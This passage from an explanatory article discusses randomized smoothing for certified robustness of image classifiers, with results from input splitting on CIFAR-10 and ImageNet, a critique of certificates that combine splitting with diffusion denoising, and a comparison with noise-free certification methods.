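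On CIFAR-10, with training on noisy images, splitting raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 42.4% to 50.2%, about twice the gain on ImageNet. If splitting worked by removing a handicap of large images, it should have helped more on ImageNet, where the images are larger. Two data sets are too few to settle this, but the results fit the view that splitting exploits redundancy between neighbouring pixels.

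Xia and colleagues report still larger gains when they combine splitting with a diffusion denoiser, such as a rise from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. These figures aren't valid certificates, because the proof requires each vote to depend on its own half alone. To help the denoiser, they recombine the two noisy halves before denoising, so a perturbation of one half can affect the votes of both. They argue that a perturbation aimed at the classifier has little influence on the denoiser, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover perturbations aimed at both.

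### How far has ImageNet certification come?

The table below compares three sets of ImageNet results, taking the best valid result at each radius.

| Results | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Xia and colleagues, 2024 | 58.4% | 44.1% | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 25.2% |

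The networks, test images and numbers of noisy copies differ, so small gaps between results mean little. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose by about 15 points in six years, mostly because base classifiers improved, since the certificate for a single Gaussian vote was already tight in 2019. The guarantees remain very weak against ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 covers a change of only 1.3 brightness steps in every coordinate.

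Methods without noise avoid the sampling limit, and their guarantees hold with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence, but they have to analyse the network itself. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, the strongest noise-free method they tested was by Wong and colleagues. With the same small network, smoothing certified more images than that method at all but the smallest radii, and with a larger network it did so at every radius.

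Noise-free methods are clearly faster once the classifier is in use. Saremi and Srivastava point out that smoothing needs about 100 runs of the network to label one image, even without a certificate. A network whose own labels were provably constant around each input would need one run, but they consider such a network extremely difficult to train at the size modern image classification requires.
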